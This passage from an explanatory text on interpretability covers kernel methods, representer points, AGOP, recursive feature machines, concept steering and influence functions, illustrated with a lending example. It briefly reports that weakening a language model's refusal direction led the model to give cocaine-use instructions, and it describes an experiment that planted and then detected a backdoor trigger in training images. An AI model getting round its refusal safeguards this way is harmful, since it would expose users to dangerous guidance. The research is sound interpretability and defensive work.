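The bank's neuron from the previous section is $\max(0,\; w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + c)$, where both weights are 1 and $c = -1$. When it is active, its gradient with respect to $(w_1, w_2, c)$ is $(x_1, x_2, 1)$. The kernel for customers at (1, 2) and (2, 1) is the dot product of their gradients, 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 5. If the bank learns that the customer at (2, 1) should have scored 3 instead of 2 and takes a training step of size 0.01, the weights become 1.02 and 1.01, and $c$ becomes −0.99. The other customer's score rises from 2 to 2.05, and this increase of 0.05 is the step size times the error times the kernel. A customer with a clean record still scores 0, because the neuron is inactive for her and her kernel with every other customer is 0.

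With very small steps on all the training examples at once, the output for any input $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = \sum_i e_i \, \Theta(x, x_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the current error on training example $i$ (the target minus the output, if training minimises squared error). *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives this equation in three lines and then explains why it looks hopeless to work with. The kernel is a sum over all the weights, of which the strongest networks have trillions, it depends on the random numbers with which training started, and it changes as the weights change. If training moved the bank's $c$ from −1 to 0.5, for instance, the neuron would become active for the clean customer, and her kernel with the customer at (1, 2) would jump from 0 to 1.

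In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that these difficulties disappear in networks with infinitely wide layers. With so many neurons, each weight has to move only a tiny distance, so the kernel stays as it was at the start, and the random starting values average out. If the outputs start at zero and training on squared error runs to the end, the result is

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i \, \Theta(x, x_i), \qquad a = \Theta(X, X)^{-1} y$$

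where $\Theta(X, X)$ is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training examples and $y$ lists their targets. An infinitely wide network is thus a kernel machine in the strict sense, with fixed weights and a fixed kernel.

### Real networks learn features

The infinite-width limit leaves out feature learning, in which the inner neurons of real, finite networks come to respond to useful patterns, such as curves or cats, during training. The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* explains why this stops in the limit. The output adds up contributions from $N$ neurons, so each needs to change by only about $1/N$ to correct the output, and as $N$ grows no single neuron changes noticeably. A neuron that detects cars would have to exist by luck before training began. A commenter on the post objected that combinations of neurons might still change. The post's author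 conceded that such a network could carry over some learning from one task to another, but only the minimum possible.

In *Label-Aware Neural Tangent Kernel*, Chen, He and Su (2020) identify a related fault: the infinite-width kernel depends on the network's design but not on the labels. They imagine photographs that each show a cat or a dog next to a bench or a chair. A good kernel for telling dogs from cats should treat a dog next to a chair and a dog next to a bench as alike, while a good kernel for telling chairs from benches should treat the same two pictures as opposites. A fixed kernel cannot do both. Likewise, if a bank trained two infinitely wide networks of the same design, one to predict default and the other to predict fraud, it would get the same list of "most similar" customers from each.

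In experiments, kernels have been less accurate than the trained networks they would replace. Chen and colleagues quote a result on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, in which a 21-layer network classified 75.57 percent correctly and its infinite-width kernel 64.09 percent. Their own kernels, which include information about the labels, gained one to two percentage points on versions of this task. Another comparison, described in the discussion under the forum post, used solutions to the kernel equations for networks of ordinary width. The kernel solution trailed the trained network by 0.5 points on handwritten digits, 13 on CIFAR and 18 on part of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Making the networks much wider narrowed the gap but didn't close it. An explanation based on the infinite-width kernel would therefore describe a different model from the one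 that made the decision, and a less accurate one on hard tasks.

### Following the kernel through training

Pedro Domingos proposed to let the kernel change and keep track of it. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, starts from the equation for $df(x)/dt$ and adds up the changes from the start of training to the end:

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i \int e_i(t)\, \Theta_t(x, x_i)\, dt$$

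Here $f_0(x)$ is the output of the untrained network. Each training example already has its own term. To give the terms the shape of a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel as the tangent kernel summed over the whole of training, and the weight as the average error during training, counting most the moments when the two inputs were most alike:

$$K(x, x_i) = \int \Theta_t(x, x_i)\, dt, \qquad a_i = \frac{\int e_i(t)\, \Theta_t(x, x_i)\, dt}{\int \Theta_t(x, x_i)\, dt}$$

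The result holds for any network architecture, provided that training takes very small steps. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) notes that it still holds when the step size changes during training, because this only multiplies the contribution of each moment of training by a number. Domingos concluded that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, and that knowing this "greatly ameliorates" the lack of interpretability.

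The difficulty is that $a_i$ depends on $x$. Suppose the network's error on one past borrower was 4 in the first half of training and 1 in the second. His tangent kernel with applicant A was 3 and then 1, and with applicant B it was 1 and then 3. If each half lasts one unit of time, his path kernel with each applicant is 4. He contributes 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13 to A's score and 1 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 7 to B's, so his weight is 3.25 for A and 1.75 for B. The same borrower can therefore have different weights for two equally similar applicants, depending on when in training the similarity arose.

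Domingos acknowledges in a remark that the weights and the constant depend on the new input. He also gives a version that makes every weight the same and moves the errors inside the kernel. Bell and colleagues object that a similar formula does not produce a kernel, because the resulting function includes the error on only one of its two inputs and is therefore not symmetric.

The objection doesn't affect the split into one term per example, so a lender could still tell applicant A that this borrower contributed 13. But she would no longer have a fixed weight to check the figure against. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) give a more formal reason to want a fixed weight in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*. They prove that any explanation by training examples that meets five requirements must consist of a fixed weight for each example times a kernel. One requirement is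 that an example with no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other. They say that two of the five are there mainly to guarantee the mathematical properties of a kernel, so the theorem will not persuade anyone who doubts that kernels are the right form.

### An exact version

Real training also takes steps of finite size, which the path kernel does not account for. Bell and colleagues correct for this by following the weights along a straight line from the start of each step to its end. The gradients of the training examples at the start of the step determine this line. The new input's gradient changes along it, so they use the average. The inner products of that average with the training gradients then give the exact change in output. Integrated gradients are complete for the same reason, but their line runs through possible inputs instead of weights.

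This gives a separate kernel machine for every training step. Merging them into one requires each example's weight to stay constant throughout training. Bell and colleagues achieve this for classifiers by treating the logarithm of the predicted probability as the network's output. The usual training loss is minus that logarithm for the correct class, so it changes at a constant rate as the output changes. They also need the untrained network to give the same output for every input, so they initially set the last layer's weights to zero.

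On an artificial three-class problem, the kernel machine reproduced a small network's outputs to the limits of the computer's precision. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it matched a small image network when its kernel averaged the gradient over 200 points within each training step. It did not match the network with a single point per step, which corresponds to the earlier approximations.

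However, giving every example the same weight makes the explanation less informative than it sounds, because all the differences between examples are then inside the kernel. The kernel also reflects the network's errors during training, because the logarithm of a probability barely responds to the network's weights once the network is nearly certain. A high kernel value can therefore mean that a past borrower resembles the applicant, or that the network kept getting that borrower wrong for most of training. Bell and colleagues found that kernel values did not follow the ordinary distance between inputs, that examples near the boundary between two classes counted somewhat more than others, and that most contributions reflected an overall change in the network's internal representation. They also note that the network's weights could follow a different path within each training step, for example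 changing one after another, and still produce the same outputs. Such a path can divide the total differently among the training examples, just as the choice of path changes a feature attribution.

The method is also hard to use in practice because it requires a copy of the weights from every training step and the gradient for every training example at each step. For 50,000 examples and 10,000 steps, that is 500 million gradients, each with as many entries as the network has weights.

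### The last layer alone

A cheaper approach treats everything up to the last layer as given. Let $z(x)$ be the list of activities in the last hidden layer, so that the output is $f(x) = \theta \cdot z(x)$. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, assume that training minimises the average loss plus a penalty $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on large last-layer weights. Where training has settled, the derivative with respect to $\theta$ is zero, and rearranging that condition gives

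$$\theta = \sum_i \alpha_i \, z(x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2 \lambda n} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial f(x_i)}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $L_i$ the loss on example $i$. The output is then

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, z(x_i) \cdot z(x)$$

This is a kernel machine with fixed weights. Yeh and colleagues call the training examples with the largest terms in its sum representer points. Positive terms raise the output and negative terms lower it.

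If a network was trained without the penalty, the method retrains its last layer to imitate the original outputs. For VGG-16, a well-known image network, retraining the layer and calculating all the terms took less than a minute. The negative terms were useful in one example, where a network mistook an antelope for a deer. The training images that most suppressed "antelope" showed antelopes with other animals but were labeled as the other animals, a problem a developer can address.

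*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) observes that representer points depend only on the final layer's representation, which limits what they can prove about a decision. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving one training example slightly more or less weight, can use the whole model. If a network has learned to represent a postcode as a sign of poverty, it did so in the earlier layers, which representer points do not examine. Tsai and colleagues tested how much this matters on small networks. They deleted the examples that each method identified as lowering a prediction and measured how far the prediction rose. With the example weights calculated in the same way, the rise on CIFAR-10 was 2.26 for the last-layer kernel and 3.26 for the tangent kernel of the trained network. For a classifier of toxic comments, the rises were 1.34 and 2.08. On handwritten digits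 there was hardly any difference.

The split is also not unique. Take three past borrowers whose last-layer activities are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a network with $\theta = (1, 1)$. Weights of 1, 1 and 0 on the three borrowers produce this $\theta$, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. An applicant with activities (2, 1) scores 3 either way, but the score is attributed entirely to the first two borrowers under the first set of weights and entirely to the third under the second. Tsai and colleagues prove that such alternatives give the same output for every input, so no test of the outputs can tell them apart. They prefer the weights that come from the loss, as in the formula for $\alpha_i$, because these reflect how sensitive the loss is to each example. This choice is sensible, but an applicant should know that it is a convention.

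### A kernel surrogate for a finished network

The most thorough test of kernel explanations gives up on an exact rewriting and asks how close a kernel machine can come. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, use the empirical NTK of the trained network, so that the kernel includes whatever features the network has learned. For a classifier the full kernel compares every class output for one input with every class output for another. With 50,000 training images and ten classes, the table has 500,000 rows and as many columns. Engel and colleagues shrink it a hundredfold by comparing each class only with itself and adding up the results. They call this the trace NTK:

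$$K(x, x') = \frac{\sum_c g_c(x) \cdot g_c(x')}{\sqrt{\sum_c \lVert g_c(x)\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_c \lVert g_c(x')\rVert^2}}$$

Here $g_c(x)$ is the gradient of the output for class $c$ with respect to the weights. The denominator scales the result so that any input has a similarity of 1 to itself.

The next step is to fit a surrogate model to the network's labelled training data. The surrogate is a kernel machine with one set of example weights per class. Each training example's attribution is its weight times its kernel value, plus an equal share of the surrogate's constant term. These attributions add up exactly to the surrogate's output. Whether they explain the network depends on how closely the surrogate's output matches the network's.

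Engel and colleagues compare the network with the surrogate using Kendall's rank correlation instead of accuracy, since two models can be right equally often but wrong about different cases. For each pair of test inputs, they check whether the network and the surrogate agree on which input gets the higher probability for its correct class. The correlation is the share of pairs on which the two models agree minus the share on which they disagree.

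| Network | Task | Network accuracy (%) | Surrogate's difference (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Two digits | 99.64 | +0.03 | 0.71 |
| Convolutional | Two digits | 98.4 | −0.2 | 0.86 |
| Convolutional | Two CIFAR classes | 94.94 | −2.1 | 0.71 |
| Convolutional | Two kinds of clothing | 97.95 | −2.2 | 0.88 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 93.07 | −0.28 | 0.78 |
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-10 | 93.33 | −0.29 | 0.79 |
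| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 93.91 | −0.4 | 0.70 |
| BERT-base | Is a sentence grammatical? | 83.4 | −0.1 | 0.78 |

In a direct comparison, the trace NTK also did better than the last-layer kernel used in representer points, which reached 0.63 on ResNet18 and 0.52 on BERT-base, a 2018 language model. This suggests that the earlier layers matter to an explanation.

### What 0.78 means for one person

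Engel and colleagues consider these correlations evidence of high faithfulness. A correlation of 0.78 means that the two models put 89 percent of pairs in the same order. But in a thought experiment with two equally common classes, Engel and colleagues show that two independent models that are both nearly always right would reach 0.5, simply because both separate the classes. The Pearson correlation, which Yeh and colleagues had used, would be close to 1 in the same case. Part of the agreement on the two-class tasks may therefore reflect accuracy alone. The correlation between two separately trained copies of the same network would be a better baseline than zero.

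They also found that, for the trace NTK on ResNet18, training the surrogate on the network's outputs instead of the correct labels lowered its correlation with the network from 0.78 to 0.44. One would expect training on the outputs to raise it. They suspect that a surrogate trained on the labels does better because it solves the same problem as the network did. If so, the surrogate is to some extent a second model of the task that happens to resemble the network.

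For a contested decision, the correlation over the whole test set matters less than whether the surrogate agrees with the network on the case in dispute. The published figures for ResNet18 allow a rough estimate of how often the two disagree. The network misclassified about 690 of 10,000 test images and the surrogate about 720. Both gave the same wrong answer for 75 percent of the images that at least one of them misclassified, so they disagreed on about 200 images, or 2 percent of the test images. But people mostly contest decisions they believe are mistaken, and the surrogate failed to reproduce about one in eight of the network's mistakes.

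The surrogate can also misclassify images that the network classifies correctly. One test photograph shows a horse and its handler in front of a trailer. The network classified it as a horse, with "truck" a close second, but the surrogate classified it as a truck. The surrogate's attributions for that image would therefore explain a decision the network did not make.

A lender could catch such cases by running both models and withholding the explanation if they disagree. Even when the models agree, they may have reached the result in different ways, and Engel and colleagues say they cannot guarantee otherwise. They also found that kernel classifiers built from a network were much easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to the input than the network itself. If an applicant asks whether a slightly higher income would have changed the outcome, the lender should therefore use the network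 to answer, not its surrogate.

### Five borrowers out of a thousand

An explanation by example is usually a short list of the most similar past cases. Engel and colleagues never found that a few training examples dominated the attributions. The average attribution from the relevant class always lay within the middle half of the distribution, so a few outliers could not have produced it. They conclude that showing only the top examples may be misleading.

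Suppose a lender's surrogate uses 1,000 past borrowers, and a high score leads to refusal. The five borrowers most similar to an applicant each add 0.02 to her score, for a total of 0.1. The other 995 each add only 0.004, for a total of 3.98. The five therefore supply about 2.5 percent of her score of 4.08. If the lender showed her those five, she might spend weeks proving that their records were wrong. But removing them would only lower her score to 3.98, and she would still be refused. A faithful explanation would be that she moderately resembles many people who defaulted, which is hard for anyone to dispute.

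The spread of attribution across many examples depends partly on the kernel. Engel and colleagues say it comes from the scaling in the denominator of the trace NTK, which stops examples with very large gradients from dominating. The attributions looked different without this scaling. They suggest that a surrogate based only on nearest neighbours might recover a short list of examples. Different sets of weights can also produce the same outputs, so "the bulk decides" may be a fact about this way of describing the network rather than about the network itself. Showing that a handful of examples accounts for a decision requires adding up the terms.

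The most similar training examples can still help an auditor. In another experiment, Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels to "deer". The network learned to label nearly any image with a yellow square as a deer. The researchers then found the five training images most similar to each test image, and flagged the test image if at least three of them had been tampered with. With the trace NTK, 99.99 percent of the flagged images contained the square, and the method flagged 100 percent of the images that contained it. With the last-layer kernel, the corresponding figures were only 1.65 percent and 51 percent.

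This is a strong result for finding a planted shortcut, but it does not show that the surrogate explains the network. An unscaled version of the kernel also detected the squares almost perfectly, although its surrogate had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the network on the tampered images, compared with 0.57 for the trace NTK. The test also relied on knowing which training images had been altered. An auditor who did not know would have to look at the five neighbours and notice the squares. A yellow square is easy to notice, but a slight difference in how one hospital's scanner renders bone would be much harder to spot.

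### Cost and larger models

Computing the trace NTK took 389 hours for ResNet18 and 1,200 hours for BERT-base on a single high-end graphics processor. Engel and colleagues cut this to 1.12 hours for ResNet18 and 22 minutes for BERT-base by compressing each gradient to 10,240 numbers with a random projection, a technique adapted from TRAK, a method for tracing outputs to training data. The rank correlation dropped only from 0.78 to 0.74 for ResNet18 and from 0.81 to 0.80 for BERT-base, so computing time is no longer a serious objection for models of this size.

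BERT-base has about 110 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Since 2025 researchers have applied tangent kernels to much larger models, mainly to choose or value training data. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) tracks the kernels of two language models with 8 billion weights during training to classify the sentiment of financial texts. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) tests the assumption behind tangent kernels, that outputs change in proportion to changes in the weights. The error was around 2 percent across the paper's main tests, and further checks covered language models with up to 34 billion weights. This is encouraging for fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model to a new task and the weights change only a little. But the paper's surrogate model assigns credit to whole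 training tasks, so a lender could not use it to tell a refused applicant which past borrowers mattered. Even a kernel that covered individual fine-tuning examples would leave out everything the model had learned before fine-tuning.

The number of possible outputs is a harder obstacle. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026), which uses tangent kernels to value training data, notes that solving the full kernel equations for $n$ examples and $k$ classes takes time proportional to $(nk)^3$. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so even 1,000 examples would take roughly $10^{24}$ operations. The usual shortcut adds up all the outputs before taking the gradient. Engel and colleagues expect a compressed version of this shortcut may be the only feasible option for models with many outputs. In their tests, the compressed version had a rank correlation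 of 0.72 with BERT-base, which chose between two answers, but only 0.41 with ResNet18, which chose among ten.

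## Can kernel methods show which features a network has learned?

The kernel surrogates in the previous section match an applicant with past borrowers, but they don't show what makes two borrowers alike. A bank that wants to know whether its network relies on debt, or on something it should ignore, such as a postcode, needs a description of the whole model. Researchers have tried to get one from kernels either by starting from the network's sensitivity to its inputs or by looking for patterns in the neural tangent kernel.

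### Averaging without cancelling

The obvious summary of a model's sensitivity is its average gradient, but this can be badly misleading. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2$, with data at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = -1$. The gradients are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which average to zero, so $x_1$ looks as irrelevant as $x_2$, which the function never uses. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) multiplies each gradient by itself before averaging:

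$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

The entry for $x_1$ is now (2² + (−2)²)/2 = 4, and the entry for $x_2$ is 0.

The entries off the diagonal show which features work together. In the lender's network from the first section, the gradient was (5, −7) for the woman with debts of 30,000 dollars and (3, −3) for the man with debts of 20,000. The AGOP over these two applicants is

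$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 17 & -22 \\ -22 & 29 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix stretches its eigenvectors without turning them, and each eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) explain in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that small changes to the data affect the output most, on average, along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Here that eigenvector is (0.61, −0.80) and its eigenvalue is 45.8, while the eigenvalue for the perpendicular direction is 0.2. So for these two applicants, the score depends almost entirely on one quantity, roughly income minus 1.3 times debt.

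The numbers depend on the units. If the lender recorded income in thousands of dollars instead of tens of thousands, the entry for income would fall from 17 to 0.17, even though every decision would stay the same. Analysts therefore need to put the features on a common scale first.

### Do the weights follow the AGOP?

One can calculate the AGOP of any model that has gradients. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, made a much stronger claim, which *Science* published in 2024: training builds the AGOP into the network's weights. If $W$ is the weight matrix of a layer, the diagonal of $W^\top W$ adds up the squared weights attached to each of the layer's inputs. The claim is that

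$$W^\top W \propto M^s$$

where $M$ is the AGOP with respect to the layer's inputs and $s$ is some positive power (1 in the original version).

When a network trains on a single example $x$ and its first-layer weights start at zero, each training step adds some multiple of $x$ to each first-layer neuron's weights. The output therefore responds only to changes along $x$, and both matrices are multiples of $xx^\top$. The proofs for many training examples need stronger assumptions, such as later layers that are infinitely wide and keep their random starting weights.

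The main support is therefore experimental. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular datasets and found a median correlation above 0.85 between the two matrices. They started the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted the starting weights before comparing, which probably raised the correlation.

Their most useful experiment for an auditor used a network that judged with 90.79 percent accuracy whether people in photographs were wearing lipstick. The diagonal of the AGOP highlighted the eyes. When the researchers replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy dropped by only 3.66 percent. Replacing the eye region picked out by the AGOP reduced accuracy by 27.22 percent, to slightly above chance. The AGOP identified the eyes without anyone having to suspect them beforehand, and the replacement test confirmed the finding on the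 network itself. The test would have been even stronger if the researchers had also replaced other regions of the same size.

### Where the claim fails

Tansley and colleagues proved that in networks without nonlinear functions the right power is $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of layers, if the layers start out balanced. In one of their examples, the two matrices already had a similarity of 0.915 before training, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so a high score alone is weak evidence of learning.

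They also found a simple nonlinear network that breaks the rule:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2)$$

One neuron reads $x_1$ and the other reads $x_2$, so $W^\top W$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If all combinations of signs are equally common, both inputs are positive a quarter of the time, and the AGOP has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it. No power of that matrix removes the off-diagonal entries. The claim becomes exactly true if we add a third neuron that reads $x_1 + x_2$ but doesn't affect the output.

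Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) report a more worrying failure in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*. They trained a small network to compute $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ on data in which nearly every input was (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, small changes in $x_3$ or $x_4$ alone don't affect the output, so the AGOP mostly reflects $x_1$ and $x_2$. But the weights for $x_3$ and $x_4$ must be large, because the coefficient of $x_3x_4$ is fifty times that of $x_1x_2$. The similarity between the AGOP and the matrix built from the weights was below 0.068. An alternative formula reached 0.994. It is derived, like representer points, from the condition that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is zero.

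Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, tests only the weaker requirement that the two matrices share eigenvectors. Even this agreement depends on the layer and on which eigenvectors one compares. In Nyström's experiments, good agreement could also arise from larger mismatches cancelling out inside the network. The evidence thus supports the claim that agreement is common in trained networks, but not that it is universal.

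An auditor can use the AGOP without settling this dispute, since it describes the function the network computes, however the weights are arranged. But two of the counterexamples still matter to her. The one with $x_3$ and $x_4$ shows that an average over ordinary cases can hide a feature that is decisive in rare ones. The one from Tansley and colleagues adds a fast ripple to a simple function, giving $\frac{1}{n}\cos(n^2 x_1) + x_2$. With $n = 10$, the ripple changes the output by at most 0.1 in either direction, but it is so steep that the AGOP entry for $x_1$ is about 50, compared with 1 for $x_2$.

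### Recursive feature machines

An ordinary kernel machine can't learn features, because someone fixes its kernel in advance. Radhakrishnan and colleagues use the AGOP to learn from the data how much each feature should count. Their recursive feature machine (RFM) has the kernel

$$K_M(x, z) = \exp\!\Big(-\gamma \sqrt{(x - z)^\top M (x - z)}\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The procedure is short:

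1. Set $M$ to the identity matrix, so that all features count equally.
2. Fit a kernel machine to the training data with the current $K_M$.
3. Calculate the AGOP of the fitted model.
4. Use it as the new $M$, and repeat from step 2.

If the fitted model in the example above were $x_1^2$, the new $M$ would have 4 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Two customers who differed only in $x_2$ would be at distance zero and count as identical, while differences in $x_1$ would count double.

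On the 121 tabular datasets, RFMs averaged 85.37 percent accuracy, compared with 83.76 for the same kernel without feature learning and 79.37 for neural networks. This supports replacing networks with kernel machines, but it doesn't prove that networks learn through the AGOP. Boix-Adsera and colleagues got practically the same accuracy when they put their alternative matrix into the same procedure (85.22 percent, compared with 85.10 with the AGOP on 120 datasets).

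On 12 face-classification tasks, the leading eigenvector of the RFM's matrix had a correlation above 0.99 with that of the network's first layer. However, an RFM trained on the same data is a separate model, so an auditor can use it to get an idea of what a network has probably learned but then has to check the network itself.

### Finding concepts in language models

Raw inputs are of little use for finding concepts in language models, so researchers apply RFMs to activations, the numbers that each layer produces as it processes a text. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), an early version of a February 2026 *Science* paper, uses prompts that people have labelled as containing a concept or not. As few as 64 prompts can be enough. At each layer, the method trains an RFM to predict the label from the activations and takes the leading eigenvectors of its AGOP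 as the concept's directions. A detector then measures how far a new text's activations point in these directions at each layer and combines the results across all layers.

On HaluEval, a test of spotting made-up answers, a detector built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was right 93.8 percent of the time. When asked directly, the same model was right 60.0 percent of the time, and GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, was right 65.2 percent of the time. The activations therefore contain information that doesn't show up in the model's own answers. But the AGOP accounts for little of the detector's accuracy, because replacing the RFMs with plain linear regression still gave 92.9 percent. When the detector used only the best single layer, linear regression did slightly better than the RFM.

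Beaglehole and colleagues also use the directions to steer what a model writes, by adding a multiple of a concept's direction to the activations at every layer. When they steered Llama towards the footballer Cam Newton and asked what "Newton" is known for, it described a football career instead of the laws of motion. When they used directions from linear regression, it said Newton had invented the baseball. RFM directions performed best overall among five kinds tested on translating Python programs into JavaScript.

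UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that the *Science* paper covered 512 concepts. Finding and steering one took less than a minute on a single graphics processor and required fewer than 500 training samples. When the researchers weakened the concept of refusal, a model gave instructions for using cocaine. They couldn't test closed models such as Claude.

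Later work uses RFMs as a standard component. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) includes them among five methods for extracting a concept's direction. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tested concept monitoring on 11 tasks with four models. On JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, RFM accuracy averaged over layers ranged from 78.5 to 91.75 percent, depending on the model. Two methods based on fine-tuning scored between 59.5 and 68.75 percent.

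Steering is better evidence than a correlation, because researchers intervene and the output changes. It shows that a direction can produce a behavior, but not that the model used that direction when it generated a particular answer. Beaglehole and colleagues say there is no prior reason that a direction that distinguishes English from Chinese should also switch the output from one language to the other, and they regard this as an open problem.

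### Eigenvectors of the tangent kernel

RFMs need someone to name the concept first. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) looks for features without labels, using the table of tangent-kernel values between all pairs of inputs in a dataset. Each eigenvector of this table assigns one number to every input. Suppose a bank has five customers, the first three of one kind and the last two of another, and the kernel is 1 for two customers of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The leading eigenvectors are then proportional to (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), which identify the two groups.

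Lin's experiments, first published in October 2025, began with networks whose features are known. One was a toy model of superposition, in which a network has to store 50 features in fewer neurons. The kernel's eigenvalues, ranked from largest to smallest, dropped sharply after the number of features that the network could reconstruct, and again after the total number of features. The leading eigenvectors matched the features once Lin accounted for how much each feature mattered in training.

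Another network learned to add two numbers modulo 29, so that 20 + 15 gives 6. Researchers already knew that such networks use sines and cosines of the inputs and of their sum. The first 56 eigenvectors contained nearly all the sines and cosines of the first number (scoring 27.54 out of 28), and the next 56 contained those of the sum (26.53). Random vectors scored about 1.8. However, the sines and cosines of the first number were present before training, because they follow from how the network receives its inputs. An eigenvector that matches a feature therefore doesn't prove that the network has learned it. Those of the sum emerged during training, fastest around when the network began to solve new problems.

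Lin then studied Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, using 1,024 short passages from simple stories. For each of 14 grammatical features of the next word, such as whether it is a noun, she used half the passages to pick the best-matching eigenvector and the other half to test it. The eigenvectors beat a standard analysis of the activations on 13 of the 14 features. Examples where the next word was a noun scored higher than examples where it wasn't 99.4 percent of the time, but for words like "the" and "a" the figure was only 75.8 percent. Lin points out that these results are correlations, and nobody has shown that changing the model along these eigenvectors changes its behavior.

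### What the four users get

The auditor benefits most, because she wants to know about the model overall and may not know what to look for. The lipstick example shows how this can work, but it relied on photographs in which the eyes are always in about the same place. If a hospital's mark appeared in a different corner of each X-ray, its effect would spread across many pixels and might not stand out.

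She may also find a direction that she can't name. Eigenvectors of the AGOP are always at right angles to each other, but human concepts need not be. In the network with one neuron for $x_1$ and one for $x_2$, the eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two inputs, even though the network handles each input separately. With 142 features instead of two, a direction may mix all of them.

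The findings suggest what a developer could change in a network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues kept only the 2 percent of pixels that mattered most to a network's first layer, retrained the network on them, and often improved its accuracy on images of faces. The developer would still have to judge whether those pixels are relevant to the task, because retraining this way could make a lipstick detector rely even more on the eyes.

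A professional checking one case could use a concept detector as a warning. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are made up, and the detector correctly classifies 94 percent of both true and made-up answers. It flags 47 of the made-up answers but also 57 true ones, so more than half of its warnings are false alarms. The warnings also come without reasons that she could check.

A refused applicant can learn almost nothing about her own case from the AGOP, because it is the same for every applicant. It also squares the gradients, so its entry for debt doesn't show whether more debt raises or lowers her score. If the lender added 10 points to every score, it would approve her and many others, but the AGOP would not change. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) combines the matrix with the gradient for a single case to give her a score for each feature, but this is again feature attribution.

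## Can a prediction be traced to the training data behind it?

A bank that discovers its network relies on postcodes will want to know which training records led to this. The direct test is to leave out a record, train the network again and compare the predictions. Testing a million records this way would take a million training runs, so researchers instead use training-data attribution, which scores each record by its estimated effect on a given prediction.

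### Leaving out one borrower

Suppose a lender predicts how many payments a borrower will miss by multiplying the borrower's debts, in tens of thousands of dollars, by a single weight $\theta$. Ana had debts of 1 and missed 1 payment, Ben had debts of 1 and missed 3, and Cara had debts of 2 and missed 4. The weight that minimises the squared error is 2, so the model predicts 6 missed payments for an applicant with debts of 3. If the lender refits the model without Ben, the weight falls to 1.8 and the prediction to 5.4.

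The influence function, a tool from statistics, estimates this change without refitting. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to neural networks. Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on training example $z$, and let the trained weights $\theta^*$ minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. Now give $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises

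$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta)$$

At the minimum the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ shows how fast the trained weights move:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

Here $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Each example normally counts for $1/n$, so leaving $z$ out means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying by the gradient of the output gives the estimated change in the prediction for a new input $x$:

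$$f_{\text{without } z}(x) - f(x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

The last term, $\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$, measures how much a small change in the weights would change the loss on $z$. $H$ measures the curvature of the training loss. Its inverse is large in directions where the curvature is small, so the weights move further in those directions. $\nabla f(x)$ converts the movement of the weights into a change in this applicant's prediction. If the loss is half the squared error, Ben's loss gradient is −1, the curvature is 2 and the applicant's gradient is 3. The estimated change is ⅓ × 3 × ½ × (−1) = −0.5, which gives a prediction of 5.5, while retraining without Ben gives 5.4. The estimate is slightly off because the formula still includes Ben in the curvature.

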